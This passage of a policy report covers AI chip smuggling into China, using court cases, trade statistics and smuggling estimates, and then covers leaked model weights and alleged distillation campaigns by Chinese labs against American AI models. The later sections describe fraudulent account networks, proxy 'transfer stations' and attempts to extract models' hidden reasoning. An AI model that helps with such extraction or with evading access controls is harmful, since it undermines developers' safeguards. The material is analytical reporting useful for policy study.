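These amounts are tiny beside Company-1's $2.5 billion. The true figures are almost certainly higher, because C4ADS counted only chips that the records named. The records show that a Chinese public institution can name a restricted chip in a written contract, but they don't show that universities are a major channel.

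The analytics firm WireScreen found that Tsinghua University in Beijing awarded contracts for restricted chips, including the H100, between November 2025 and May 2026. From 15 January 2026, the United States would consider licences for chips no more powerful than the H200, so an H100 bought in May 2026 could in principle have arrived legally.

Chinese military units have also tried to buy Nvidia hardware. The New York Times analyzed 3,800 procurement records from 2019 to 2025 and found such attempts in about 500 of them, involving nearly every branch of the armed forces, according to Tom's Hardware. A tender does not show whether the unit received the hardware, and any attempts before October 2022 predate the US controls on these chips.

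### Does the Chinese state direct the trade?

The court records contain no order from a Chinese official to any of the smugglers. Where they describe how a deal began, the motive was commercial. Feihu allegedly turned to mainland customers because its first buyer could not pay, and the US attorney in Manhattan said the Supermicro defendants acted "to drive sales and generate revenues".

Much of the money came from China, which shows that the customers were Chinese. It included the $50 million sent to Hsu and his company, the payments to ALX and, according to Taiwanese prosecutors, Feihu's funds. Where the records identify the payers, they describe them as companies. Universities and military units spend public money, but the known university purchases are small. C4ADS says most of the universities it identified have ties to the government or the defence industry. Since most leading Chinese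 universities are public, such ties are too common to show that the government arranged a purchase.

China's government could probably stop much of the trade. Its customs officers held up licensed H200 chips at the border, and its regulators told companies not to buy the H20. But American export controls are not Chinese law, so a dealer in China can generally resell a chip that left the United States illegally, although evading Chinese customs is illegal. Chinese buyers of chips smuggled out of Taiwan or Texas may therefore have little to fear at home. China tolerates this trade, much as it tolerated Li Fangwei for years while he supplied Iran.

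The lack of evidence for state orders is some evidence that there were none, because American prosecutors would have good reason to publicise any they found. But prosecutors can convict an exporter without proving who was behind a Chinese customer, and they cannot question people in Beijing. If an official did give orders, they probably passed between people who have not testified in an American or Taiwanese court.

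The best reading of the records is that private suppliers sell to Chinese buyers for profit, that some of those buyers belong to the state, and that Beijing tolerates the trade. A particular military purchase could still be state procurement in the full sense, and so could Megaspeed's business if the suspicions about Chinese intelligence are true.

### Many brokers, few suppliers

Khan was Libya's only source of centrifuge designs, but no one has an equivalent role in the chip cases. Different people ran the operations in Texas, New York, California and Taiwan, and the public records don't connect them through a common broker. Several operations were active at once. Hsu was shipping chips in spring 2025, when large numbers of Supermicro servers were allegedly moving through Company-1, and Feihu placed its order later that year. This pattern would be expected if chip brokers are easy to replace.

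The exception is access to large quantities. Company-1's purchases were worth more than five times the combined sums in the Hao Global and Earthmade cases, and prosecutors attribute them to a man who sat on the manufacturer's board. Feihu also allegedly depended on insiders at Nvidia and Supermicro. Such insiders are probably much harder to replace than a trader who buys a few servers at a time.

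The cases share lawful suppliers. Nvidia designed the chips in all of them, and Supermicro's products appear in at least three: its own case, the Taiwanese case and the ALX case. ALX reportedly bought more than 200 H100 chips from Supermicro. A diagram of all the sales would look like a star with legitimate companies at the centre. Investigators cannot close these companies down as they closed Khan's business, but they can ask them for records, as the Commerce Department did with Nvidia.

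The arrests do not yet show how quickly other smugglers replace a lost hub. Charges often come long after the shipments, so a case announced after Liaw's arrest in March 2026 may concern goods that left well before it. In the Taiwanese case, the indictment came five months after the arrest, but the order dates from the year before. Researchers would need data on shipments known to have left after March 2026 to test whether losing an insider reduced the trade.

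## Trade statistics and models: how much gets through

Court files describe how particular servers reached China, but not what share of the trade they made up. Customs statistics cover every declared shipment, including ones nobody investigated, and since 2022 researchers have used them to track sanctioned goods into Russia. For chips, several groups have also built models that start from the known cases and add an estimate for the undetected ones.

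### Mirror statistics

When goods cross a border, the exporting and importing countries usually both record them. Mirror statistics compare the two records. If Germany records $10 million of pump exports to Kazakhstan and Kazakhstan records $6 million of pump imports from Germany, either $4 million worth of pumps went somewhere else or the two countries counted differently.

Countries count differently for many innocent reasons:

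- Exporters usually report the value of goods at the port of departure, while importers add insurance and freight. Imports should therefore come out slightly higher.
- Customs officers watch imports more closely than exports, because they collect taxes on them.
- Goods that leave in December may arrive in January.
- Two customs offices may file the same item under different product codes.
- Countries generally record imports by where the goods were made and exports by their last known destination. If a trader in Singapore sells a Malaysian-made server on to China, Malaysia may record an export to Singapore while China records an import from Malaysia.
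- Goods that only pass through a free-trade zone may never enter the host country's figures.

Most of these differences change slowly, so a gap that opens abruptly when sanctions begin, and opens widest for sanctioned goods, is much better evidence of evasion than a large gap alone.

### Russia's missing imports

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, so researchers depend on its trading partners' records. *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) uses data on exports from the European Union and Britain between January 2017 and December 2023. It focuses on Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, which belong to a customs union with Russia. Goods can move from these countries into Russia with few checks, and European goods often cross Russian territory to reach them.

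The study makes three comparisons at once: before and after the sanctions, the three countries and the rest of the world, and sanctioned goods and other goods. Suppose exports of sanctioned goods to Kazakhstan rise by 80% and exports of other goods there rise by 50%, while exports of both to the rest of the world grow equally fast. Neither a boom in Kazakhstan nor worldwide demand for the sanctioned goods can easily explain the extra 30 percentage points.

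European exports to Russia more than halved after March 2022. Exports of sanctioned goods to the three neighbours rose about 25–45% more than exports of other goods. No such difference existed before the sanctions, and the new routes appeared within two to four months.

The mirror statistics suggest that many of these goods never reached the three countries. From 2017 to 2021, the countries recorded roughly as much arriving from Europe as Europe recorded sending. In 2022 the ratio of recorded imports to recorded exports fell by more than 40 percentage points, and it fell further in 2023. More than $2 billion of goods a year left Europe for these countries but were never recorded as arriving. This missing trade made up about half of the abnormal exports.

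The goods most likely stayed in Russia. Goods bound for Russia's other neutral neighbours have to leave the customs union, and border officials probably record whether they do. The drop in those countries was only about a tenth as large, a difference that slow freight or careless record-keeping would not explain. The missing trade in dual-use goods also declined somewhat, relative to other goods, after the EU restricted their transit through Russia in February 2023. Chupilkin and colleagues found only weak signs of false product descriptions, such as declaring an industrial X-ray machine as a dental one.

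Rerouting on this scale still replaced little of the trade Russia had lost. An earlier version of the research, *The Eurasian roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2023), found that European exports to the three countries had grown by 50% to 252%, depending on the country. But the countries are small, and the extra exports came to only around 10% of the fall in direct sales to Russia. The later version, *The Eurasian Roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2025), put the offset at less than 10% overall but at more than half for numerous individual products, and the product-level figure matters more to a factory that needs one type of bearing.

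In *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) of the KSE Institute in Kyiv studied a narrower list of 50 types of goods that Western governments consider critical to Russia's war effort. They report that the value of Russia's imports of these goods fell by more than half for an extended period, and that China's share rose from 25–30% before the war to 75–85%. They saw little sign of large-scale diversion through the customs union, which is compatible with the 10% figure.

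For processors and some other chips, however, Hong Kong was the main replacement for Western suppliers. The chips may still be Western, because trade statistics record the country that sold the goods, not the company that designed them. Ukrainian authorities regularly find Western components in Russian weapons.

### What Russia pays

Risinger and Hilgenstock also estimated how much extra Russia pays. They divided the price Russia paid for each product by the price other importers paid, and capped extreme prices so that a few mistyped entries would not distort the averages. By 2025 Russia was paying China about four times what China's other customers paid, a premium of about 300%. But across all suppliers, Russia's premium over the world price was below 50% for most of the war.

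Both figures can be right because they use different benchmarks. Suppose a machine part costs Russia $40 and China's other customers $10, while importers around the world pay $30 on average because many of them buy more expensive Western parts. Russia then pays 300% more than China's other customers but only 33% more than the world average. Russia also bought some goods, such as wireless equipment, at a discount from non-Chinese suppliers.

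A price premium can have causes other than sanctions evasion. Russia already paid China more than other customers did in 2021, perhaps because it was buying better versions or smaller quantities. The premium changed most clearly for computer-controlled machine tools, the only category in which Russia's imports have grown. It rose from a modest level to nearly 300% after Russia had lost most of its other suppliers. China never joined the sanctions, so its exporters face less legal risk than smugglers do, and much of the premium probably reflects Russia's weak bargaining position. The premium did not jump in December 2023, when the United States threatened foreign banks that financed the trade.

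Rising prices also mean that trade values understate how much the sanctions reduced supply. A 2024 study by Bilousova and others, cited by the trade-credit insurer Atradius, found that Russia's import prices for components from the American chipmakers Analog Devices and Texas Instruments rose 2.2 times and 2.6 times, respectively, between 2021 and 2023. If a country's spending halves while prices double, it receives a quarter of the quantity.

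### Servers from Malaysia

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, applied mirror statistics to the chip trade in *Geopolitics of AI*. It found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI says this gap is consistent with about $3 billion worth of chips being smuggled to China.

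This gap is the reverse of the one in Central Asia. There, goods recorded as leaving Europe never arrived, whereas here China recorded imports from Malaysia that Malaysia had not recorded as exports. A smuggler would have good reason to create such a gap. Malaysia requires a permit to re-export advanced American AI chips, so an honest declaration there could expose the shipment. Dealers in China can generally resell such chips, so a false declaration there would only add a risk.

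Malaysian seizures fit this explanation. On 15 October 2026, customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport found 30 servers with advanced AI chips, worth about $12 million, declared as ordinary electronic goods. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that officials link the same suspected group to at least five cases worth over $25 million. That total is less than 1% of the gap, although the gap covers earlier years.

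Freight and insurance can explain little of the difference. Even if they added 10% to the price, $0.6 billion of exports would become only $0.66 billion of imports. The more serious innocent explanations are that Malaysian-made servers reached China through traders in Singapore or Hong Kong, or that goods passed through a free-trade zone without entering Malaysia's figures. Companies do assemble servers in Malaysia, and not every server contains restricted chips. The Central Asian study suggests testing these explanations by checking whether the gap opened when the controls tightened and whether ordinary computer equipment shows a similar gap.

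Shipments into Malaysia are also suggestive, but less so. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion worth of computers to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. But Malaysia was building data centres at the time, and buyers everywhere were rushing to buy ahead of an American licensing rule planned for May 2025. The export figures also don't track what happened to the servers after delivery.

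Individual shipment records are more precise but cover much less. The 50 shipments of restricted chips that C4ADS traced to Hong Kong and China were worth about $13.4 million, or 0.4% of the Malaysian gap. Such counts miss shipments that smugglers label "electronic components" instead of naming the chip. Some of the high-value shipments had no recorded insurance, freight or weight, and had a declared import value of zero.

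According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, one Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million worth of these chips on one day in March 2025. That day accounts for about 65% of the total. Some of the other chips went from Taiwan to Vietnam, which has chip-testing facilities, so there was a plausible legitimate reason to send them there.

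### From alleged cases to a total

The most detailed estimate of the whole trade is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026). It measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. An older A100 chip counts as about a third of an H100e, and a newer B200 as about two and a half. The estimate covers chips physically moved into China by the end of 2025 and excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

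The model estimates the total in two ways. The "diversion" estimate adds up cases, reported by prosecutors and journalists, in which someone allegedly took chips out of lawful supply chains. These cases come to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The Supermicro case accounts for 141,000 H100e and Megaspeed for 111,000, together 89% of the diversion total. The Megaspeed figure is based on the difference between the at least 136,000 Nvidia chips the company had imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia counted at its sites.

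Epoch AI then reduces the alleged amounts, because some allegations are false or exaggerated and some chips never reached China. It also scales the total up, because it assumes that investigators and journalists have discovered only part of the trade, with a median of about 25%.

Simply dividing 282,000 by 24.5%, the exact median in a footnote, gives 1.15 million H100e. Yet the published median for the diversion side is about 530,000. Most of the difference comes from the reductions:

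1. For Supermicro, the model assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of servers went to China. The middle of that range is 75% of the alleged amount, or about 106,000 H100e.
2. For Megaspeed, it assumes that anywhere between none and all of the 50,000 missing chips did. The middle is about 55,000 H100e.
3. The other cases add 30,000, which brings the total to 191,000.
4. A general allowance for inaccurate reporting, with a median of 80%, reduces this to 153,000.
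5. Dividing by 24.5% gives about 624,000.

This is still 18% too high. The model also applies separate uncertainty to each of the smaller cases and draws its inputs at random thousands of times (Monte Carlo simulation), so the median result can differ from a calculation that uses a middle value at each step. Multiplying the median of 530,000 by the 24.5% detection rate implies that about 130,000 H100e of the alleged 282,000 reached China.

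The detection rate has a much larger effect than any of these details.

| Share of smuggling detected | Total if every allegation is right (282,000 H100e) | Total after the reductions above (153,000 H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 24.5% | 1.15 million | 624,000 |
| 28.3% | 1 million | 541,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 353,000 | 191,000 |

Epoch AI gives two ranges for this rate, a 90% interval of 10–80% in the main text and 10–60% in the footnote. If the model uses a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that might vary several-fold, the median is the square root of the product of the two ends, which is 28.3% for 10–80% and 24.5% for 10–60%. The stated median fits the footnote's range better, but the rough calculation above comes closer to the published 530,000 with 28.3%, so it is unclear which range the model used. The choice matters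 mainly at the low end of the estimate, because both ranges start at 10%.

There is little direct evidence for either range. Epoch AI based the rate partly on detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%). It argues that smuggling resembles fraud more than it resembles the drug trade, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also uncover earlier shipments. The argument is sensible, but nobody has records on every chip broker comparable to the tax returns that a tax authority can check.

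When two cases dominate a model of this kind, its estimate also depends on whether those cases happen to be noticed. If neither Supermicro's servers nor Megaspeed's had attracted attention, just as many chips would have reached China, but the alleged total would have been 30,000 H100e. Dividing that by the same 24.5% would have given about 122,000 before any reductions, roughly a tenth of the figure above.

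In November 2026, The Information alleged that a network linked to Megaspeed had moved around 240,000 chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, to China. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* describes the chips as H100s, H200s and some A100s, and notes that Reuters could not verify the claim. Epoch AI used an import count of only 136,000 chips for Megaspeed, so a large part of the alleged total would have had to come through other companies.

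If the allegation is right, it would raise the alleged total from 282,000 to at most about 411,000 H100e. Keeping the detection rate at 24.5% would raise the unreduced estimate from 1.15 million to 1.68 million. But the newly reported chips may be part of the undetected smuggling already included in the estimate, in which case the estimate stays at 1.15 million and the detection rate rises to about 36%. A new case alone can't show which of these has happened.

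### Counting dealers in China

The model's second side, "resale", starts from the market inside China, where dealers advertise to find customers. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. The New York Times found a similar number a month later. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by what each might sell in a year, then adds an allowance for chips that users import without a dealer.

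For 2024, it assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each, or about 120,000 chips in total. Epoch AI estimates that around 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers, which raises the total to about 144,000. A few very large dealers can push it much higher. One company reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips in the three months of 2025 when the United States was blocking sales of Nvidia's H20.

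The multiplication counts a chip twice if one dealer sells it to another. Some dealers may also have exaggerated their business to reporters who might have been customers, while others had reason to keep quiet. These errors differ from those in the diversion estimate, which is the main reason for making both.

Some of the dealers' prices also help to test estimates of smugglers' markups. About 2,000 chips with an estimated manufacturer's price of $50 million sold for $103 million, a markup of 106%. Another 4,800 went from $180 million to $230 million, a markup of 28%. This range is wider than the industry executive's 30–50%. With no other costs or penalties, sellers could lose 51% of their goods in the first case and 22% in the second before they stopped making money.

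The resale-side estimate has a median of about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. The diversion-side estimate ranges from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI combines the two by taking a weighted average of random draws, with more weight on the diversion side, and gets a median of 660,000 with an interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

This median is closer to the resale figure, even though the resale side has less weight, because both estimates have a long upper tail. For example, if two estimates are each equally likely to be 300,000, 500,000 or 1 million, both have a median of 500,000. They form nine equally likely pairs, and the median of the pairs' averages is 650,000, because one high draw raises an average more than one low draw reduces it.

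Averaging also narrows the interval, and the combined lower end of 290,000 is higher than that of either estimate. The narrower interval is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are largely independent. They are not entirely independent, because five cases appear on both lists and both lists draw on the same newspaper investigations. If one of the two methods might simply be wrong, an interval closer to the original ones, from around 200,000 to 2 million, is more appropriate.

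### How far the estimates agree

Two other estimates give smaller totals. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the think tank CNAS, estimates how many chips smugglers took to China in 2024. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, uses that estimate and adds its own simulation for 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% interval | Main inputs |
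|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 chips | Press reports on dealers and their sales |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 194,000–1.3 million H100e | Grunewald and Fist for 2024; press reports and the Supermicro case for 2025 |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000–1.6 million H100e | Alleged cases; Grunewald and Fist's ranges for dealers |

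The three results share data and methods, so they don't independently confirm each other. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from Grunewald and Fist, and Epoch AI used their method and some of their numbers for the resale side of its estimate. Both later estimates also use the Supermicro allegations. When that case became public, ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

ChinaTalk and Epoch AI disagree more about the type of chip than about the number. Epoch AI's total number of chips is 23% higher than the other two sources' 2024 and 2025 figures combined. Its total in H100e is 47% higher than ChinaTalk's, mainly because Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell family. ChinaTalk also simplified the 2024 figure by counting each of the 140,000 chips as one H100e. Epoch AI calculates that Grunewald and Fist's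 mix of H100s and older A100s was equivalent to only about 103,000 H100e.

The importance of smuggling to China depends on the comparison. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing capacity is roughly a third of China's total and 3% of the world's. ChinaTalk estimates that smuggled chips make up about a quarter of the capacity inside China, but only a sixth of its total of 2.8 million H100e, which includes chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries. A second ChinaTalk article reached almost the same total by estimating how much computing China's AI models need. This gives the total some support, but doesn't show how many of the chips were smuggled.

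The Malaysian trade gap is a more useful check because it does not depend on journalists or prosecutors finding a case. At the Supermicro case's ratio of dollars to computing power, $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e, or about 128,000 if the servers held only H100s at around $25,000 per chip. On these estimates, this one route would account for between a fifth and a quarter of Epoch AI's median, or less if the declared values included a smuggler's markup. If most of the gap is smuggled AI servers, a total in the hundreds of thousands is believable, but the gap cannot show whether the total is closer to 300,000 or a million.

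### 2026

All three estimates stop at the end of 2025 or earlier. Epoch AI declined to predict whether smuggling would rise or fall after that. Smuggling had grown between 2024 and 2025, partly because the United States had blocked the H20, but by April 2026 the rules had become looser on paper and investigators had disrupted several large operations.

In October 2026 Epoch AI published a database that uses customs and production records to estimate where AI chips end up. According to Epoch AI, about 10% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to China, including chips that China makes itself. The database doesn't estimate how much of each country's share was smuggled.

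Separating smuggled chips from legal ones has become harder because Nvidia sold China some H200s under licence in 2026. Estimates of smuggling for that year will have to subtract those deliveries.

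## Incident reports: stolen, leaked and copied AI models

Model weights cross borders as data, so customs officers can't open a crate and count them as they can with servers. Any number of people can run copies of the same model at once, whereas only one laboratory at a time can install a given centrifuge. As with Khan's electronic weapon designs, nobody can prove that every copy is gone.

### Moving and running a copied model

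The size of a weights file is the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the model) times the bytes used to store each one. The Chinese developer Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, built GLM-5.4 on a model with 750 billion parameters, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. At two bytes each, which is common, those parameters take up 1.5 terabytes. Rounding the numbers more coarsely shrinks the file but usually reduces the model's quality somewhat.

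To run at a useful speed, a model normally has to fit in the combined memory of its chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so a server with eight of them has 640.

| Bytes per parameter | File size | Transfer time at 1 gigabit per second | H100s needed to hold the weights | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,500 GB | 3 hours 20 minutes | 19 | 3 |
| 1 | 750 GB | 1 hour 40 minutes | 10 | 2 |
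| 0.5 | 375 GB | 50 minutes | 5 | 1 |

Larger models need more chips. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, openly released the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 in July 2026, according to the Russian technology site vc.ru. Even at half a byte per parameter, running it would take three such servers, whose chips would cost about $600,000 in total at $25,000 each. Those servers could handle a modest number of users, but a company with millions of customers would need far more.

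Chip controls therefore limit what someone can do with a copied model, but barely affect anyone who only wants to run it privately. The American rule of November 2026 on overseas data centres applies above roughly 750 H100s, while three servers hold only 24.

### Thefts and leaks

A model, or part of what it can do, can reach a new holder by four routes.

| Route | What the new holder gets | Where a broker could make money |
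|---|---|---|
| Theft by a hacker or employee | The full model | Selling the file, or extorting its owner |
| Leak by someone with permission to use it | The full model | Hardly anywhere once the file is public |
| Lawful open release | The full model, with a licence | Hosting or adapting it, which is legal |
| Distillation | Some of the model's skills, in a different model | Selling access or saved conversations |

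Theft is harder to observe than leaks or copying. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of employees' discussions about its technology. The New York Times, which revealed the intrusion in July 2024, reported that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. More recently, Google's Threat Intelligence Group warned that hackers were going after proprietary models and source code, and named model weights as a target for espionage and extortion (CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*).

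A company can be targeted without having its model weights stolen. But it might not notice if they were copied, and if it did, it would have commercial reasons not to disclose it.

One of the best-known leaks involved Meta's LLaMA, a family of models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, with little effect. The smallest model took up only 14 gigabytes, and hobbyists soon had a compressed version running on laptops. That July, Meta published the successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

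In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an old Mistral model. Mensch publicly suggested that the uploader might consider giving Mistral credit.

In both cases the leakers gave the files away, without a broker or buyer, and nobody is known to have been paid. As with chip diversion, the developer had to trust an outside recipient to keep to the terms.

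### What distillation transfers

In distillation, a developer asks a stronger "teacher" model many questions, saves the answers, and trains a "student" model on them to answer similarly. The developer can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

Copying a model's abilities can take little data. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 examples and trained the smallest LLaMA model on them, all for less than $600. The resulting model followed instructions much better than the original LLaMA. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents,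 including that paper, for The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

The most valuable material is the teacher model's reasoning, the steps it writes out before its final answer. A student model trained on these steps can learn methods it could not easily infer from answers alone. American companies therefore hide most of this reasoning or show only a summary, and much of the recent dispute is about attempts to get around these restrictions.

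Distillation does not copy the teacher's weights, reproduce all its abilities or replace pretraining, the long and expensive first stage that gives a model its basic capabilities. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA in *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that blocking distillation mainly affects post-training, the later refinement of a model, while limits on computing power affect the pretraining of flagship models. The student's developers also don't learn how the teacher's developers trained it. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave a developer waiting for others to make the next breakthrough.

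A model distilled from another doesn't automatically inherit its safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) claims, based on the company's own research, that distillation can help a student model acquire dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the training conversations contain little about those subjects, because better reasoning helps with almost everything. This is plausible, but it concerns capability, and whether the student refuses dangerous requests still depends on its own developers.

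### The accusations

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported a total of over 16 million exchanges through approximately 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. In its September report, Anthropic accused seven companies, including the original three.

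| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May–July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May–July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
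| SenseTime | Not accused | No count |

The September figures total about 190 million, and Alibaba accounts for roughly 80% of that. In June, Anthropic told two senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, using about 25,000 accounts. That period overlaps with the one covered by the September figures, so the two counts should not be added together.

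The rise since February doesn't show how fast distillation grew, because the periods differ and Anthropic may have become better at spotting it. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much someone copied. Anthropic says Zhipu used most of its exchanges in one ten-day period to clean up material it had already collected, and that Alibaba also used Claude to help build its own research infrastructure.

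Anthropic attributed the campaigns using network addresses, account data and information from other companies. The most persuasive detail is that when Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, nearly half the traffic moved to it within 24 hours. Alibaba's traffic supposedly peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly one per account every 100 seconds. People don't use a chatbot at that rate around the clock, though automated coding tools might.

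OpenAI has made similar accusations. In a February memo to a House committee, it said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that hid where requests came from. It also mentioned networks of unauthorised resellers (Taipei Times, 2026). On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt in July to extract its models' hidden reasoning through 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users. OpenAI placed people associated with Moonshot at the core of the effort, but it was less certain than Anthropic. It did not know whether all the operators were working together, and said that the attempts had not necessarily succeeded (Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*).

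Independent researchers confirmed part of this by showing that hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models could be recovered. The companies closed the gaps after the researchers reported them. The findings show that the method worked in early July, but not who else used it. Joachim Schaeffer, one of the researchers, told The Stack that there was "no proof" that any developer had trained on such material.

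The accusers have interests of their own. Anthropic competes with the companies it named, supports chip controls, and asked Congress in the June letter to tighten them. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* pointed out that Anthropic is also defending itself against music publishers who say it copied lyrics to train Claude, which Anthropic calls fair use. None of this makes the counts wrong, but they come from logs that only Anthropic can inspect, and a company report, unlike an indictment, does not have to stand up to cross-examination.

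### Brokers who sell access

The accused companies needed intermediaries to reach Claude from China, and this trade looks much more like chip smuggling. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, described the market in the newsletter ChinaTalk in May 2026. It centres on "transfer stations", overseas servers that pass a customer's request to an American model as if it were their own and send back the answer. Account merchants supply the stations with logins, and other specialists provide phone numbers, payment cards or people willing to pass an identity check. Secondary resellers buy access wholesale and sell it on shopping sites.

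Most of the proxies' customers are not AI laboratories but people such as students, professors and programmers who simply want to use Claude. Qian argues that Anthropic and the White House were wrong to describe the proxies as something laboratories had set up for distillation. In February, Anthropic itself described one network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, which partly supports Qian's argument.

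Unlike chip brokers, who charge a markup, transfer stations sell access to AI models at 70–90% below the official price. They do this partly by splitting one flat-rate subscription among several users, collecting free trial credit, or using stolen cards. Some operators also cheat their customers. Researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center audited 17 such services and found that a supposed Gemini model scored 37% on a medical test, compared with 84% for the real one.

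Saved conversations may be the more important source of income. Operators can record every question and answer, and logs of real programming work make good training data. In May, Qian considered it unverified that operators were systematically selling these logs. In September, Anthropic said that SenseTime had bought transcripts from data vendors, who had got them from intermediaries that recorded their users' conversations.

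Anthropic also alleges that MiniMax ran its own access service through a shell company with no visible connection to MiniMax, which would make that company a front. It says that over ten days Moonshot secretly forwarded to Claude almost 300,000 requests from customers who thought they were using Kimi, and kept at least some of the answers for training.

Access brokers are even easier to replace than chip brokers. Qian says that few participants run more than one or two links in the chain, and that a banned proxy can be replaced within hours. If a pool of accounts lasts a week and takes six hours to replace, the service works 97% of the time. According to Anthropic, Alibaba lost a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts and quickly moved to a second.

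Resellers can also afford heavy losses. If an account costs $20 and would bring in $100 if it lasted long enough, the markup is 400%, and the reseller breaks even when bans close 80% of the accounts before they earn anything. Chip smugglers can't afford such losses because their markups are much smaller.

### Chinese replies and American action

The accused companies have said little. None of the three named in February had responded when TechInformed reported the accusation, and in September DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to AP for *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Moonshot did deny in July that distillation explained Kimi K3's performance, and credited changes to the model's architecture.

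China's government has replied more fully. Its Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said American developers had themselves disclosed distilling Chinese models (National Law Review, *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*). The state newspaper Global Times quoted an expert, Tian Feng, who thought the Americans were trying to deny others the means they had used to get ahead. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*), a company that was on Anthropic's list three months later.

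The ministry is right that distillation is normal, but the accusations concern how the companies got the answers. Using stolen cards and false identities is fraud whatever the purpose, but existing law covers the copying itself less clearly. LawAI explains that trade-secret protection requires reasonable efforts to keep something secret, and anyone with an account can get ordinary answers. It thinks the case would be different for a model's full hidden reasoning, which the companies sought, according to the September reports.

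American officials have so far warned more than they have punished:

- In April, the White House published a memo promising to share information with AI companies and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable.
- In mid-June, Reuters reported that the government planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on its trade blacklist. It held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.
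- In July, Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu and got no firm commitments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions the same month.
- On 8 September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six companies. The agencies advised American developers to look for unusual accounts, share intelligence, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers.

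When Reuters asked about distillation on 17 November, the Commerce Department referred it to officials' earlier statements.

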